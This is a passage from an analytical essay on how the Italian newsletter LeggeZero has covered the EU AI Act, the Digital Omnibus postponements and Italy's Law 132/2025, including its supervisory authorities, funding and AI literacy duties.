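Finally, LeggeZero calls for a huge public education effort, and complains that its writers had seen no advertisement, television programme or influencer explaining what to do when you see a label. This reply best fits the evidence, because the side effects in the US and EU survey arose when people took a label about where content came from as a judgement on whether it was true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also recommend teaching users the difference, but they call for research on whether this would prevent the side effects.

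The issue closes with the newsletter's disclosure that its writers use AI for text and images but answer for the result themselves. With careful human checking and named people in charge, the text would probably qualify for the exception for reviewed text, even if AI had drafted parts of it. That exception doesn't cover images, so a realistic AI-made photograph would need its own label where readers first see it. A general statement at the end of one issue would not be enough.

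## The case for the Act, its delays and its burdens

LeggeZero's doubts about labels concern one article of the AI Act. The newsletter has supported the law as a whole since LeggeZero #3, which welcomed the December 2023 political agreement for reasons that did not depend on the final wording.

### Why LeggeZero wanted a binding law

The essay argues that general ethical principles and codes of conduct are no longer enough to protect people's rights as AI advances. Before the Act, developers faced few legal constraints apart from the GDPR.

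In August 2025, for example, more than 100 people, including four Nobel laureates, sent OpenAI an open letter asking how it would balance profit against the public good and keep its original ethical commitments. LeggeZero's *Dove eravamo rimasti?* (#86) noted that OpenAI had not replied and did not have to. The AI Act would probably not have forced an answer, since its duties concern AI systems and models, and the letter was largely about how the company governs itself.

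LeggeZero also argued for regulating AI early. According to issue #3, lawmakers regulated digital platforms late, perhaps too late, to prevent harm to children and to democracy. Issue #86 repeats the comparison with platforms and adds hate speech, addiction and loss of privacy to the list of harms. The comparison is a good reason to start early, but it does not show that lawmakers can tell at the start which rules they will need. For instance, the Commission's 2021 proposal did not cover general-purpose models, and negotiators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared.

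The essay's remaining argument is about how the EU made the law. From April 2021 the institutions held hearings and consultations and negotiated with interested groups and all 27 member states. LeggeZero concludes that democracy works, and predicts that this participation will make the Act a reference point for lawmakers elsewhere and for the organisations that must apply it.

An open process gives people a reason to accept a law they would have written differently, but it is weak evidence that the law's duties are well designed. The process also looks worse in the essay's own account of the last weeks, when some governments, including Italy's, tried to make significant changes to the text that Parliament had approved. Experts and campaigners petitioned against weakening it, and the negotiators settled the matter in a marathon session.

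By mid-2025 the newsletter was more cautious. LeggeZero #80 observed that countries were writing AI laws around their own values, with Europe prioritizing individual rights and the United States technological leadership. It added that nobody yet had the data to say which approach works best.

### The two dangers it conceded

LeggeZero #3 called the expected two-year wait before the Act applied a major problem, because AI was developing so fast that the law might be obsolete before it fully took effect. But it said companies needed that time to adapt without excessive cost. For the interim, it pointed to the AI Pact, a Commission initiative in which organisations volunteer to meet the Act's key duties before these become binding.

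This reply fits poorly with the essay's first argument. If codes of conduct cannot protect people, neither can a voluntary pact, because the companies most likely to cause harm have the least reason to join. The pact is more useful for helping companies that already intend to comply prepare.

The other danger was that the rules would cost AI companies too much, especially small and medium-sized ones. Belisario gives no estimate and does not say which duties would be expensive. He suggests amending the law after an initial period if the criticism proves right, and insists that Europe must produce innovation as well as protect freedoms.

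Lawmakers did amend the Act, but earlier than envisaged in the essay. They changed the rules for high-risk systems before those rules began to apply, so they had no experience of what compliance actually cost.

### The original and amended dates

The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025. The Official Journal published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July 2026. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

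The postponement is meant to give the EU time to finish the technical standards and guidance that companies need in order to comply. According to Tufarelli and La Porta, the Commission first wanted the start date to depend on its decision that these were available. The final text has fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan around but will arrive even if the standards are late again.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Digital Omnibus |
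|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | New wording from 27 July 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except for the marking of older systems' output |
| Machine-readable marking, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
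| Bans on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products regulated under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The December 2026 marking deadline covers only older systems, so a provider that relied on LeggeZero #130 and launched a new image generator in September 2026 would have broken the law from the first day. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that negotiators shortened this grace period, which the Commission had wanted to run until February 2027.

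Other guides to the new dates need checking too. The law firm DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the right marking date in its text but a date one year too late in its table. It also gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for each country to have a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where companies test new systems under an authority's supervision. Tufarelli and La Porta give 2 December 2027.

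### How long the wait has become

LeggeZero's two-year estimate was too long for some rules and too short for others. The original bans applied six months after the Act entered into force, and the duties for general-purpose models applied after a year. But the wait has grown to three years and four months for Annex III systems and to four years for regulated products. ChatGPT will have been public for five years when the Annex III duties start, which is no longer very early by the newsletter's own comparison with social media.

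Each month of delay also lets more high-risk systems onto the market before the duties begin. Under Article 111, most of these systems are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must eventually comply in any case. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarifies who benefits from this rule.

A long wait can make some provisions of the Act obsolete but not others. Annex III lists uses, such as selecting job applicants, so it covers software that ranks CVs regardless of the underlying model. The list of bans became outdated sooner, as it did not expressly cover "nudification" apps and lawmakers had to add them.

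### What critics say about the Omnibus

That addition illustrates a complaint about how the EU writes its laws. Finocchiaro sees adjustments in the AI amendments but no substantial novelty, and describes the new ban as a continuation of the European lawmaker's "analytic" approach. An analytic law spells out individual cases, while a more general law would set a standard and leave authorities and courts to apply it. A detailed list lets a company look up its own product, but each new kind of harm may need another regulation.

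In *Il DDL del Governo su IA, spiegato bene* (#22), its April 2024 issue on the Italian bill, LeggeZero advised parliament to pass only strictly necessary rules and leave the rest to soft law, meaning guidance that authorities can update quickly. This is compatible with its distrust of ethical codes, because such guidance would explain binding duties. But this approach may only move the burden from the law to the guidance, and issue #80 warns against laws that need hundreds of pages of guidelines before anyone can follow them.

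Other critics disagree about whether the Omnibus went too far or not far enough. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus was mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. L'Indipendente's *L'AI Act ancora non c'è, ma Bruxelles ha già allentato le norme* (2026) objects that lawmakers had already scaled back the Act to get it passed, and have now postponed its central rules, those on high-risk systems. It reports that many civil society groups are dissatisfied, while industry is moderately pleased and wants further exemptions.

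The substantive changes give each side some support. AI in industrial machinery leaves the Act's direct high-risk regime, and the Commission will write requirements for it into machinery law. Smaller firms get more modest relief. They can use a simplified form for technical documentation, but DLA Piper stresses that the standard they must meet has not dropped. Tufarelli and La Porta likewise see no general reduction in duties. The second danger in LeggeZero #3 therefore remains, though small firms now have more time to deal with it.

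One amendment, the new Article 4a, lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A company may need such data to test whether its recruitment software scores one ethnic group lower than others. It must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

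Belisario's and LeggeZero's views on the Digital Omnibus are unclear. LeggeZero #130 uses one of the new dates but does not evaluate the amendments. Issue #99, "Effetto Trump" ("Trump effect"), came out in November 2025, the month of the Commission's proposal, so it is the first place to look for an opinion.

LeggeZero did comment on a different delay, an American proposal to freeze new AI laws for ten years, in *Dieci anni senza leggi sull'IA* (#74). It found irony in pausing the rules rather than the machines, two years after an appeal to pause AI. This suggests some wariness about postponing regulation, but a ten-year freeze is very different from a delay of 12 or 16 months, so we can't safely infer a view on the Omnibus.

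### Italy's authorities

LeggeZero #3 called on Italy to choose its supervisory authority quickly. In March 2025, LeggeZero's *Cosa prevede il disegno di legge sull'IA approvato dal Senato* (2025) (#66) listed Italy among six member states that had not formally done so. The EU deadline was the start of August, but Law 132/2025, which names the authorities, did not enter into force until 10 October.

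The law divides the work between two agencies. AgID oversees the bodies that carry out independent conformity checks. The national cybersecurity agency, ACN, supervises the market and acts as Italy's contact point for the EU. The data protection authority (the Garante) and the communications authority (Agcom) keep their existing powers. LeggeZero #80 concludes that a single AI project could force a provider or deployer to deal with four authorities, which it calls "not exactly a simplification".

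Dealing with all four authorities is possible but will probably be rare. An employer that uses software to rank job applicants would normally answer to ACN under the AI Act and to the Garante under the GDPR. It would have little reason to deal with AgID, and Agcom would matter mainly if the project involved media or online platforms. For a bank's credit-scoring system, the Bank of Italy takes ACN's place. The Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of certain systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. These would normally include ChatGPT.

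The authorities' independence may matter more than their number. Issue #66 reports that the European Commission, opposition parties and civil society groups had all objected to the choice of AgID and ACN because both are government agencies, but Parliament confirmed them.

### Money and implementing decrees

Law 132 requires public bodies to apply it with the staff and money they already have. The only exception is Article 21, which funds experimental use of AI in the services of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. LeggeZero #22 compares this requirement to two decades of "zero-cost reforms", including Italy's digital administration code, which it says went unimplemented for lack of funds. The newsletter doubts that the authorities can supervise AI, or that public offices can adopt it well, without more staff and money.

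Its comparison with France is weaker. Issues #66 and #80 compare the Italian clause, which concerns public spending, with a €109 billion French plan that was mostly private investment.

In *Butti*, an October 2025 article in the weekly Panorama, Da Rold reports the government's answer to critics in general. Alessio Butti, the undersecretary responsible for digital innovation, said that complaints about red tape made him smile, because such a powerful technology needed boundaries. In his view, clear rules reduce risk, guide investment and help small firms get from prototype to market faster. The article also cites €1 billion for start-ups and smaller companies working on AI, cybersecurity and other emerging technologies.

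LeggeZero had already acknowledged the billion euros. That money goes to companies, which leaves open how ACN will pay for inspectors or how a town council will pay for training. Butti's argument about clear rules is stronger, but it depends on the rules being complete, and Law 132 leaves many of them to later decrees.

LeggeZero counted seven such measures in the first draft of the bill and at least six in later versions. Belisario put the figure for the final law at 12. The newsletter warns that businesses and public offices may hold back while they wait, and notes that AgID never adopted the blockchain guidelines that a 2018 law required. It also criticises parliament's slow pace. During the bill's first 14 months, ChatGPT went from 180 million monthly users to 800 million weekly users. The 2023 essay, by contrast, praised the EU for taking its time to consult.

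The decree that matters most for the AI Act is the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), a draft of 51 articles. It would give the authorities the power to impose fines and carry out inspections, including unannounced ones, and require them to share information. It would also set up an Italian sandbox. LeggeZero had criticised the earlier bill for not including one.

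The Council of Ministers gave the draft preliminary approval on 10 June 2026, and on 3 July the government sent it to parliament for an opinion. The accompanying letter called the matter urgent, although AgID, ACN and the Garante had not yet given their own opinions on a text that defines their powers. The decree still needed final approval at that point. What ACN can do today depends on whether the final version has appeared in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, Italy's official journal.

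### Belisario on AI literacy

On the day Law 132 entered into force, Belisario explained why the world of work seemed unprepared, as quoted in Sandonnini's *Entra in vigore la legge 132/2025* (2025). He mentioned the 12 implementing measures and the lack of money, but said the central issue was AI literacy, without which "no law can really work".

His example was the duty of employers, professionals and public bodies to tell people which AI systems they use and how. Belisario supports the duty but doubts that everyone who already uses AI understands it well enough to give information that is more than a formality. Even a good law, he says, can be worse than none if it creates formal duties without giving people the means to fulfil them. Movimento Forense, a lawyers' association quoted in the same article, also expects professionals to issue standardised, useless notices, but wants parliament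 to repeal that provision. Belisario would rather have public institutions, professional bodies, trade associations and the media speed up training.

Belisario's claim that no law can work without literacy is too broad. A provider can put a hidden mark in an image even if its users know nothing about watermarks, and the ban on social scoring protects people who have never heard of it. Literacy matters most where the Act relies on someone's judgement. For example, an official who oversees a ranking of job applicants can only act as a safeguard if they can recognise a bad ranking.

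Some evidence also points to a training gap. LeggeZero #3 cites a Salesforce survey of more than 14,000 workers in 14 countries, about 70% of whom had received no training in using AI safely and ethically at work. Belisario has a commercial interest in closing this gap, though that does not make him wrong about it. LeggeZero sells a 24-hour course on AI for public administrations, and a new edition began 12 days after his comments appeared.

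A month later the Commission took the opposite approach. Its Omnibus proposal (European Commission, 2025) would have taken the literacy duty off companies and asked the Commission and member states to encourage training instead. Parliament and the Council kept the duty on providers and deployers but softened it. The original Article 4, as quoted by the Ordine degli Ingegneri di Palermo (2026), required measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as possible. The new version requires measures to support the development of literacy, and expressly does not require organisations to guarantee a set level for each person.

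The change is smaller than it looks, because "as far as possible" was never a guarantee. An employer must still match its measures to people's tasks and experience and to the context in which they use AI. An official who checks the ranking of applicants needs more training than a colleague who uses a chatbot to draft emails, so a single introductory video for all staff would probably not be enough.

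Article 4 covers only part of what Belisario asked for, since it does not require professional bodies or the media to train anyone. The Italian draft decree goes further, with a chapter on AI in education, the professions, work, health care and public offices. But LeggeZero #80 had already pointed out that the Italian law set aside no extra money for literacy programmes.
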